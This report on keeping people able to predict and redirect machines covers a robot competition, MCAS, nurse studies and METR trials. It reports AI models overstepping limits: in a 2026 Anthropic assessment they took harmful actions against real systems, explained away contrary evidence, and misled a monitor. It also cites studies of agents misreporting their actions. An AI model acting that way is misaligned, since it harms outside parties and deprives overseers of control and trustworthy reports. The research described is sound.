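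Requirements apply to the robot as well as the operator. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose on the screen to tell it where the real one was. When the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, so the operator could see the error. The operator adjusted the virtual hose 34 times after first placing it.

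Before the robot moved, the virtual arm showed the operator whether the robot could reach the chosen position, appearing green if it could and red if it could not. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands. The other 1% required control of individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of its five attempts at the hose task. Removing a control because people rarely use it could make similar failures unavoidable.

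### Why a preview was not enough

The team also tried to automate the grasping and lifting. It recorded a successful sequence of actions, called a script, and had the robot replay it. The robot couldn't detect whether it had gripped the hose, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check. After many failures, the team changed the script to run one step at a time and show the next action in advance. The operator could now foresee a bad grasp, but could only abort the script and record a new one. In the third version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

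During the five competition attempts, the robot ran about 50 scripts, half of them without any intervention. The operator paused scripts an average of nine times per attempt to check progress and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or using another approach.

The team came first of 26, scoring 52 of 60 points across all the tasks, while the runner-up scored 39. The two teams' robots each fell 12 times. This fits the claim that good recovery mattered more than avoiding every mistake, but a competition can't isolate the effect of a design method, because the winners may also have had better programmers or a more skilful operator. The history of the script is better evidence about directability, because the controls changed while the team and task stayed the same. However, the team did not report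 how often each version succeeded.

### Learning where a machine makes mistakes

The operator could see from the colour of the virtual arm which positions were out of reach. Most machines give no such warning, so users have to learn where errors occur. A machine's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues studied the difference between simple and erratic error patterns, and the effect of updates that break users' expectations. Their central point was that people make worse decisions when their idea of the error boundary is wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) takes up this point.

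A person can correct more of a program's errors when those errors are predictable, even if the program's accuracy is the same. In a hypothetical example, a program reads 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, and these are all the handwritten ones. A clerk who carefully checks the 100 handwritten invoices can correct every error, raising accuracy from 90% to 100%. If the errors were scattered at random, checking 100 invoices would catch only about ten of them and raise accuracy to about 91%.

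Now suppose an update raises the program's accuracy to 95%. It now gets only 20 handwritten invoices wrong, but it also makes errors on 30 printed ones in foreign currencies. The clerk, who has learned to check only handwriting, misses those 30. The final accuracy falls from 100% to 97% even though the program has improved. A supplier that reports only the higher accuracy doesn't tell the clerk where the new errors are, which is what the clerk most needs to know.

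Organisations could teach people the pattern instead of leaving them to discover it. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier tried such training, which improved people's accuracy with an image-recognition program but not with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They judged each type of problem by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that occur on that type, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers on that type divided by the number of right ones. A type with 10 wrong answers and 20 right ones has an error ratio of 0.5, which was their minimum for a pattern worth teaching.

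On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. One pattern is easier to remember than five, but a user who learned it would still have no warning of the other 89% of errors. If this also holds for newer models, users may see fewer errors as models improve but be less able to predict them. Stringham and colleagues used models that were old by 2025. A teacher would have to look for patterns again after each update.

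In one user study, training helped people anticipate when a model was likely to fail but did not measurably improve their joint accuracy with the model. One explanation is that people may correctly decide not to use the model on a problem and then be unable to solve it themselves. The training would help more if they could pass the problem to a colleague or a more reliable program.

### Whether people can predict current models

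Language models are hard to predict because good work on a difficult task does not guarantee good work on an easier one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. It also cites evidence that human predictions become less reliable as systems become more capable. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its particular errors are no guide to current models, but the second finding gives no reason to expect that better models are easier to predict.

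Klein and colleagues warned that people can predict a human colleague's actions by assuming the colleague would act as they would, but that this usually does not work with machines. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a somewhat different result from a laboratory experiment in which people predicted models' choices. For GPT-4o, people who thought AI makes similar decisions to humans had prediction errors about 8% smaller than others did. This association is small and does not show that the belief caused the better predictions.

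People learn about agents by using them, but slowly. First-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) learned what an agent could do mainly from its results, not from information it gave them beforehand. One participant expected to have to supply source material for a set of slides and was pleased to find that the agent did the research itself. That surprise was harmless, but users who discover only afterward that an agent can delete files could lose important work.

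People also struggle to learn from failures they don't notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find those describing failures in how an agent carried out a task. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, including overstepping authority, misreporting actions and using up time without making progress. They then asked 73 experienced users about concrete examples of these failures. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, and those who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had not.

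The study collected people's opinions about noticing failures but did not measure whether they caught them. Experience may make people more alert, but someone who missed a failure would also report never having had it. The results still give a reason to show new users examples of serious failures before they delegate important work. When Mittal and colleagues asked users to recall failures without examples, the users often forgot whole categories.

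Another approach is to look for recurring patterns in how agents fail. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) identifies four patterns across 900 recorded runs. Agents guessed at things they could have looked up, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, were misled by irrelevant data, and broke down under complicated work, for example by repeating the same output. A manager can turn some of these into instructions, such as telling the agent to stop and report when a named customer is missing from the records instead of choosing someone with a similar name. Such an instruction is more useful than knowing that the agent completes 75% of its tasks, because it applies to a situation the manager can recognise.

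### Asking the model what it will do

Users can also ask a model whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Claude models showed a trend towards improvement. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. A model's assurances may therefore be least reliable late in a long task, when the user has the most work to lose.

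Models' descriptions of their own habits are not a good guide either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares ways of predicting how a model will behave on tests for tendencies such as flattery and cheating for rewards. Models' reports about themselves scored an average of 0.04, where higher is better. Forecasts based on a model's own measured behaviour scored 0.30, and predictions based only on other models' behaviour scored 0.53. Evidence of how this model and similar ones have behaved is therefore much more useful to a buyer than the model's description of itself. Even with a good forecast of general habits, the office manager can't know what will happen to a particular record, so she still needs a way to intervene.

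### Automation that is wrong, strong and silent

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) examines what happens when people can neither foresee a powerful machine's actions nor redirect it. It starts from the *literal-minded* machine, which can't detect whether its model of the world matches the real one. The machine's actions make sense for the situation it represents but may be disastrous in the actual situation. Such a machine is "strong" if it has the authority to act on its own, and "silent" if its observability is poor. The danger is greatest when it is also difficult to redirect.

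Their main example is MCAS, a system that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down when it rose too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. Each push stopped after about ten seconds, but another began five seconds later for as long as the false reading continued. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

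The pilots on the first flight did not know that MCAS existed, so they could not predict what it would do. By the second flight, Boeing had issued a procedure for switching off the electric control of the tail and moving it by hand with a wheel. However, the aircraft was diving so fast that the force of the air kept the crew from moving the tail this way. Their remaining option was to switch the electric control back on, which also reactivated MCAS. Knowing about MCAS was not enough, because the crew could not stop it without also losing the power they needed to recover.

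These crashes could be blamed on an ordinary engineering mistake that comparing a second sensor with the first would have prevented. Dekker and Woods accept that individual accidents often have such remedies, but argue that fixing them one at a time leaves the general risk in place. Two accidents can't show how common that risk is, but they are a reason to give people an effective way to take over. Even designers who believe they have made the inputs reliable can't be sure they have thought of every bad input.

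### When a model explains away the evidence

MCAS acted on false data from a sensor and had no other source to check it against. A language model, by contrast, may have evidence that its information is wrong and discount it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models took harmful actions against real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

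In some of these incidents, the models wrote that their surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic first attributed the actions to this mistaken belief, but after a closer investigation it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they had been reckless in pursuing the task. The models produced a great deal of written reasoning, but it misled one of Anthropic's experimental monitors into treating the most serious incident as harmless.

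Anthropic also tested how easily new information would redirect the models by restarting them partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. One model continued its harmful actions when the evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. Another became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised what it was doing. Correcting an agent's understanding of the situation can therefore work, but it is too unreliable to be the only way of stopping it.

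Anthropic found that separate copies of one model were much more likely to recognise signs of the real world when they saw a single result without the preceding work. This suggests that a fresh copy could check an agent's work by examining the raw evidence without reading the agent's explanation. Such a check might avoid fixation on an early hypothesis, but the finding does not show how well it would work as a safeguard.

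Anthropic, the developer, had not foreseen the behaviour. Its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the problem was, because none combined signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. In a later simulated version, the worst-performing model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where people do not instruct a model to carry out an attack and additional safeguards apply. Still, ordinary users have far less information than Anthropic and can hardly be expected to predict a failure that it missed.

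### Ways to redirect an agent

People can approve an agent's plan before it starts, interrupt it to make corrections, undo what it has done, or stop it altogether. The best measurements here come from the robot competition, so they are only a rough guide to agents that work with text and software.

| Method | Evidence | Cost in attention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | Operator used the virtual arm as a preview for 99% of arm commands | Reading and understanding the plan | Problems that arise later |
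| Interrupt and correct | Nine pauses and seven corrections per robot attempt | Frequent or constant monitoring | Errors that look normal |
| Undo or retry | Team recovered from all eight failed scripts | Low until something fails, then high | Irreversible actions |
| Halt | Stopping MCAS also disabled the control pilots needed | Low until an emergency | May leave the work in a dangerous state |

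Approving a plan is most useful when the plan describes effects that the user can judge. The office manager can see the threat to the payment history in "merge 300 pairs and delete the older record in each", but not in "clean up duplicate records". Approval takes her attention only once, but a plan can't include what the agent will discover while working. It should therefore specify which discoveries would make the agent stop and return for a new decision, such as two different dates of birth in a pair.

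Interruptions can deal with such discoveries if somebody notices them. Each robot attempt was limited to 30 minutes, so nine pauses mean at least one about every three and a half minutes. One operator could not give that much attention to ten robots. Mittal and colleagues describe a user who found that supervising an agent's actions made a job take several times longer than doing it without the agent. Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that directable tools can save attention by letting people bring in AI at exactly the point they are considering. This seems plausible for short requests that the user starts, but less likely for a long job that the user has to watch.

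If the agent's steps are reversible, the user can check less often and undo mistakes. Let a check take *c* minutes, let *q* be the chance of an error at each step, and let each step completed after an error take *s* minutes to undo and redo. With a check every *L* steps, an error has on average about *L*/2 steps after it, so the user's cost per step is roughly

*c*/*L* + *qsL*/2

Checking and repair take the least attention when *L*, the number of steps between checks, is the square root of 2*c*/(*qs*), where *c* is the time a check takes, *q* is the chance that a step goes wrong and *s* is the time needed to repair each later step. If a check takes one minute, one step in 100 goes wrong and each later step takes half a minute to repair, the user should check about every 20 steps. Checking every step would take about ten times as much attention, and checking every 200 steps about five times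 as much. If the agent made a quarter as many errors, the best interval would be 40 steps, so the user would still need to do half as many checks. The calculation assumes that each check finds the error and that the user can repair everything after it. If a step can't be reversed, the user has to check it before the agent takes it.

Stopping the machine is the last resort, and designers can easily overlook it. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) examined a well-known scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At one level, the computer chooses an action and informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying list of functions does not include stopping. An agent may also need a way to stop itself. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, a model took harmful actions after trying and failing to abort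 its task.

A halt control should work without the agent's cooperation, because an agent that has misread its situation may also misread an instruction to stop. It should also let people continue the work. For the customer records, the control would cut off the agent's access, preserve the original records and list the changes already made, so that the office manager could finish the job or reverse it.

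## Testing people and machine together

The robot team had an operator work with its first script and learned that it was unusable. An organisation about to approve a machine needs similar evidence of how its own staff work with it. The machine's accuracy alone is not enough, because the damage from a misleading answer depends on who receives it and how the screen presents it.

Joint Activity Testing is a method for measuring how well people and a machine perform together on cases where the machine does well, moderately or badly. Researchers at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL) developed it in 2020. They had used it in four fields by October 2021, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*.

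The main result is a graph of joint performance against case difficulty. Suppose nurses using one warning tool get 82% of easy cases right, 80% of moderate ones and 78% of hard ones. With another tool they get 95%, 90% and 55%. Both average 80% if the groups are equally large, but the second pairing is brittle because its accuracy drops sharply on hard cases. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes graphs that show efficiency as well as accuracy, which would reveal a pair that stays accurate on hard cases only by taking much longer. In it, Morey and Rayo also have the more ambitious aim of using such curves to anticipate situations that nobody tested.

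### The steps of a joint test

The tester first chooses users, who should be the people who will do the work or as similar to them as possible. They should have the same range of experience as the staff and receive the same training on the machine. Volunteers who are keen on the tool may give an overly favorable result.

Next, the tester measures the users' unaided baseline on the same cases. Users should have the same data and time with and without the machine, so that its contribution is the only difference. Nobody should judge a case twice, because they may remember it. Half the users can judge the first case with the machine's output and half without it, then swap for the second case.

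Selecting the cases takes the most thought. If the machine is badly wrong on 5% of cases, ten cases drawn at random have a 60% chance of including none of them. A better method is to run the machine on a large set of past cases with known outcomes, rank them by the size of its error, and take some with small, medium and large errors. Each group should contain both emergencies and non-emergencies. If all the patients in the large-error group were emergencies, a nurse who judged every patient to be an emergency would seem unaffected by the machine's errors.

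The tester then varies the design while keeping the cases the same. One version might show a recommendation, another might show only the data, and another might wait for the user to answer first. Testing a single design can show that users do badly with it but gives little help in fixing it.

A test report should give the result for each group of cases separately, next to that group's baseline. Machines sometimes fail on cases that people find easy, and a single baseline would hide how much worse people do on those cases when they use the machine. Calculating an overall average requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs in real work, because the tester has deliberately included more bad cases than usual.

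### Nurses and an early-warning tool

The fullest example is an experiment by Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, who described the computer consultant in a 1985 article. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025, according to TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). The three researchers describe it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

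The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient, on a scale up to 10. They always had a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment had four conditions:

1. No AI.
2. A prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.
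3. Annotations on the chart that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition.
4. Both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants performed well if they showed high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) puts the gain at 50% to 60% and the loss at over 100%.

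A loss can exceed 100% on this measure because the percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well they distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that their unaided ratings of concern averaged 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss would close it, leaving participants equally worried about both kinds of patient. A 120% loss would reverse it by 0.8 points, so participants would worry more about the patients who were not in danger. It would not mean that they made more than twice as many mistakes.

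When the researchers examined the nurses and the algorithm separately, the algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses handled easily. The nurses could in principle have corrected the algorithm on those cases, but its misleading predictions cancelled their advantage. Follow-on analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers do not think lack of effort explains the result.

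Comparing the four conditions helps show what to change. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect in both directions, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Designers of such a tool should therefore probably work on the bar before improving the explanations. They could make it less prominent or show it only after the nurse has given a rating, but the experiment tested neither change.

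The experiment also measured how concerned participants were about a patient, not what treatment they gave. On a ward, a nurse who gave a patient a low rating might return an hour later and notice the decline, or a colleague might. The losses are therefore strong evidence that the tool can mislead people, but they don't show how many patients would be harmed.

### When the average looks good

Suppose a tool improves users' scores by 5 points on 95% of cases and lowers them by 60 points on the other 5%. The average change is

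0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 60 = +1.75 points

Reporting only this figure would make the tool look modestly successful even if it did more harm than good overall. That would happen if the harm from each point lost were more than about 1.6 times the benefit from each point gained. This could easily be true if the gains are slightly quicker reassurance for healthy patients and the losses are missed emergencies.

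A similar calculation is possible with the nurse experiment's figures. If every prediction were either as correct as the best in the experiment or as misleading as the worst, the average effect would stay positive until somewhere between 31% and 41% of predictions were misleading. A hospital could therefore measure a positive average effect from a tool that left nurses unable to recognise an emergency in nearly a third of patients.

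Averages are still useful, because rejecting a tool over its worst cases deprives other patients of its help. When results for the groups are reported separately, a hospital can look for a way to keep most of the gain, for example by hiding the prediction for a type of patient on which the algorithm often fails.

### Choosing a yardstick

The same test can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. Suppose nurses classify 80% of patients correctly on their own, the machine classifies 88% correctly, and the two together classify 85% correctly, which is better than the nurses alone but worse than the machine alone. On the cases where the machine is most misleading, nurses get 90% right alone and 45% with the machine.

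| Yardstick | Result in this example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 5 points better | Whether to give staff the machine when a person has to decide |
| Better partner alone | 3 points worse | Whether to combine the two or let one do the work |
| Worst-case loss | 45 points worse on misleading cases | Whether the arrangement is safe enough, and what safeguards it needs |
| Time | 3 minutes per patient instead of 4 | How many staff to employ, and whether the machine is worth its price |
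| Workload | Rated 50 out of 100 instead of 60 | Whether staff can keep up the work and still deal with an emergency |

None of these can replace the others. The worst-case loss is only the largest loss the test found, so it depends heavily on how thoroughly the tester searched.

A low workload can also be a bad sign. In Maier and colleagues' study of product ideas, participants found the work least demanding when the model did most of it, and they nearly always accepted its rewriting. If workload falls and the worst-case loss rises, people may have stopped checking the model's work.

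The table leaves out trust and acceptance, which many studies of clinical AI measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that these are poor substitutes for clinical benefit. A clinician may follow part of a recommendation, which a count of acceptances and rejections can't record. Even a wrong diagnosis from the machine might prompt a test that helps the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues would prefer to test clinicians on a realistic version of their whole job, for example by having radiologists write their diagnosis as they would for a real patient.

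Their criticism also applies to performance measures. A score on the exact question the machine answers may leave out most of what the clinician is trying to do. But realistic tasks are harder to score, and two experts may disagree about whether an unusual plan was good. A practical compromise is to score the decision in each case and record what the user would do next.

### Time saved and value gained

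How much time AI appears to save depends on which work the tester times. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between writing documents and changing software. A document takes one hour. A software change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

Before AI, the engineer split an eight-hour day evenly between the two kinds of work. With AI, the same work would take 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 67% more productive on the old tasks. But software changes now take less time, so the engineer does many more of them. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, which makes the gain look like 200%. Under one simple assumption about how the day's value depends on the two kinds of work, that value rises by 124%.

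Asking staff how long today's work would have taken without AI tends to give the most flattering estimate of how much time AI saves. Some of that work may be worth doing only because AI made it quick, like an elaborate chart that nobody would have spent a day on before. A tester can avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks before deciding who gets AI.

A test should also keep timing until somebody accepts the result. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined records of software work at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A test that stopped timing when the code was written would have counted the coding gains but missed the added review and revision.

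### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Asking users whether a machine helps them would be much easier than running an experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared what users believed with what happened. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on it. The developers recorded their time, including time spent on changes after review.

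| Estimate or measurement | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' belief that AI had made them faster.

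The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (r = 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody could observe directly because each developer did each task only once. A tester can therefore reasonably ask users to log how long a task took, but should not rely on their estimates of how long it would have taken otherwise.

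Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may have felt like working faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and models have changed a great deal since then. The developers also worked on large projects that they already knew extremely well, which left less room for AI to help. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows developers down. Users still can't see how long a task would have taken without AI.

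METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back, they thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the trial were working more slowly with AI. Both results could be right, because the two groups were different people doing different work.

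There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

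Self-reports remain useful for questions about experience, such as how tiring the work is, which steps are confusing and whether people want to keep the tool. They are also quick to collect. If several users make the same complaint, that is a good reason to add a case to the test.

### When people will no longer work without AI

METR's second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer AI tools, shows how a study can lose its unaided baseline. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Either result could be due to chance.

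METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long either task had taken.

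A hospital or company can avoid some of this by measuring the baseline before it introduces the machine. Afterwards, it could schedule occasional sessions without the machine for randomly selected staff, which would also show whether their skills were declining, as Greengrass recommends. METR's ideas for future trials include shorter and better-paid experiments, and giving everyone the same task instead of letting them choose.

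METR has since tried the second idea. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

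Nobody in this design has to work without AI, and the fixed task prevents people from choosing work that suits the model. The design is good for deciding whether to replace one model with another, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. A single programming task is also weak evidence of the gain on other work.

### Fourteen points to check first

A joint test requires a working prototype and a group of users, and by then a major change to the design may be expensive. Jalaeian and colleagues provide an earlier check with fourteen heuristics, short rules that an evaluator applies by judgement. The rules cover five functions that people and machines have to perform together. The evaluator uses the design as a normal user would, scores it on each rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and explains each score.

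| Function | What a good design does |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Makes relevant signals easy to notice and tell apart; arranges data so that events form recognisable patterns |
| Making sense of them | Shows the relationships and uncertainty that matter in the real situation; puts data beside past values, expectations and related information |
| Adapting | Intervenes no more forcefully than necessary; lets people take full control; lets them do more or less of the work as conditions change |
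| Shifting perspective | Shows the big picture and the details together; makes it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explains how the machine generally works and fails; explains its present decision; makes its mode and mode changes clear; lets people predict its actions; reveals where it does not match the world |

Some of these rules apply to working conditions as well as the display. For instance, an employer has to give people enough time to do more of the work themselves. A nurse responsible for 40 patients may have to accept the machine's ranking, even if the display has a well-designed override button. An evaluator can find this problem before anyone builds the tool by asking about staffing.

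Jalaeian and colleagues recommend displaying simple numbers or icons when the situation is stable and well understood, and graphs that stay on the screen when it is complex and uncertain. For example, a single number is fine for a pump's battery level, but for a patient whose condition is changing, a graph of the last six hours would show a slow rise in heart rate that the latest number alone would not.

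Jalaeian and colleagues showed that practitioners can apply the heuristics, but not that designs with high scores lead to better decisions. Researchers could test this by scoring a dozen designs, putting each through a joint test, and checking whether the low-scoring ones produced larger losses on misleading cases.

The nurse experiment is a reason not to assume that they would. Its most elaborate version gave nurses a full chart of the patient's data, with annotations marking the relevant parts, so it would probably have scored well on some rules. An evaluator might have marked down the red bar for being too forceful, but could hardly have predicted a loss of around 100%. Rayo told Ohio State University that a technology that does well on the heuristics "probably still isn't quite ready". The heuristics are best for finding obvious faults early, leaving the joint test for faults that are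 harder to foresee.

### Objections to joint testing

Joint tests are more expensive and slower than automatic tests of an algorithm, as the method's developers admit in AI Frontiers. They also take expertise in planning and statistics, although the team is working on software and a simplified guide. However, a test does not need hundreds of participants. Most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30. If 24 users each judge one misleading case, the 95% margin of error on the share who get it right is at most about 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 90% to 45% but not a rise from 80% to 85%.

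The small number of cases is harder to fix. The nurse experiment produced about 4,620 ratings of only ten patients, or roughly 115 per patient in each of the four conditions if the researchers spread them evenly. This measures people's reactions to those ten patients precisely, but the next misleading prediction may concern a very different patient. Adding participants would not help. With the same effort, each participant could rate ten patients drawn from a pool of 100. That would yield about 46 ratings per patient across the four conditions and give a much better idea of how the losses vary.

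The study could recruit so many people because students took part as a course activity. But the 12 licensed nurses supplied only about 120 ratings, or three per patient in each condition, far too few to measure how they differed from students. The developers argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But in Dratsch's mammogram study, experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, so the performance of experienced intensive-care nurses might fall less than the students' did. A hospital should run at least a small test with its own staff.

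Finally, a supplier may replace the model before the test is finished. Part of the result can still apply to the new model if the tester measures separately how people respond to accurate, moderate and misleading output. Suppose these types of output change users' scores by +20, +2 and −50 points. If 80% of the old model's answers are accurate, 15% moderate and 5% misleading, the average gain is 13.8 points. If the new model's shares are 88%, 10% and 2%, the expected gain is 16.8 points. The organisation can estimate the new shares by running the new model on past cases, without recruiting anybody.

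The estimate depends on people responding to the new model's errors as they did to the old one's. They may not, because they may trust a better model more and find its remaining errors more convincing. The misleading cases are therefore the first to repeat with real users after an update.

The repeat test needs new cases, because a supplier who learns which cases went wrong will correct them, and the new version may then pass the old test without being safer elsewhere. The method's developers therefore advise against relying on such patches and recommend using tests to help staff recognise and recover from failures. They have found significant vulnerabilities in every joint test they have run, which supports this advice. But they invented the method and Ohio State promotes it for commercial use, so results from independent teams would be more convincing.

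## Testing for situations the designers did not foresee

A test set contains only situations that somebody thought of or found in past records. Other situations will arise once the machine is in use, as they did for the technicians when their expert system's instructions left out a detail. For example, a hospital might test a drug pump with loose sensors, wrong doses and power cuts, and only later discover that the pump miscounts doses when the clocks go back.

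Testers can still learn something about unanticipated variability. They can calculate how much they can conclude from a run of successful tests, and push people and machine past the conditions the designers planned for to see how performance changes.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose people and a machine get through *N* scenarios without a failure. If their true chance of failing a scenario is *q*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The highest failure rate that we can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run 5% of the time, so

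(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05

With ten scenarios, *q* is about 26%. Bringing it down to 1% takes 299 clean scenarios, and 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

Engineers do test on this scale when the machine works alone. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, describe 5,000 simulated emergencies run on the emergency shutdown computer at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The tests were meant to support a claim that the computer would fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies.

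The conditions for this calculation are harder to meet when people are part of the test. The tests have to be independent, but a nurse remembers the last scenario, whereas the reactor's protection system restarts from the same state each time. There must also be a reliable way to recognise a failure, which is easy when the right response is always to shut down the reactor and much harder when experts disagree about a patient. Extra participants also don't count as extra scenarios; the nurse experiment, for example, had 462 participants but only ten patients.

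After a failure, engineers also have to correct the software and test it again from the beginning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a correction can introduce a new fault of unknown severity. They also show that testing brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

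### When real cases differ from the test cases

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will encounter in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% when tested on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% at the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany. Wiesbrock proposes listing the conditions a system will encounter, such as the weather and signals on a railway line, estimating how likely each is, and drawing test cases in those proportions.

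If the estimates of how often each type of event occurs are wrong, tests can provide much less assurance than they appear to. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five types of event, put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. The rarest type was expected to make up 0.2% of events, so it got only six tests. Six tests without a failure can't rule out a 39% failure rate on that type. If it actually makes up 10.2% of events, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises about fortyfold, to 4% (39% of 10.2%). About 73 tests in the right proportions would have given the same assurance.

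Another 300 tests of the rare type would have limited the worst-case increase to a factor of 2.3. That is a small number of tests, but testers can run them only for a type of event that somebody has listed. If 2% of real cases are of a kind that appears nowhere in the tests, the system could pass a million tests and still fail every one of those cases.

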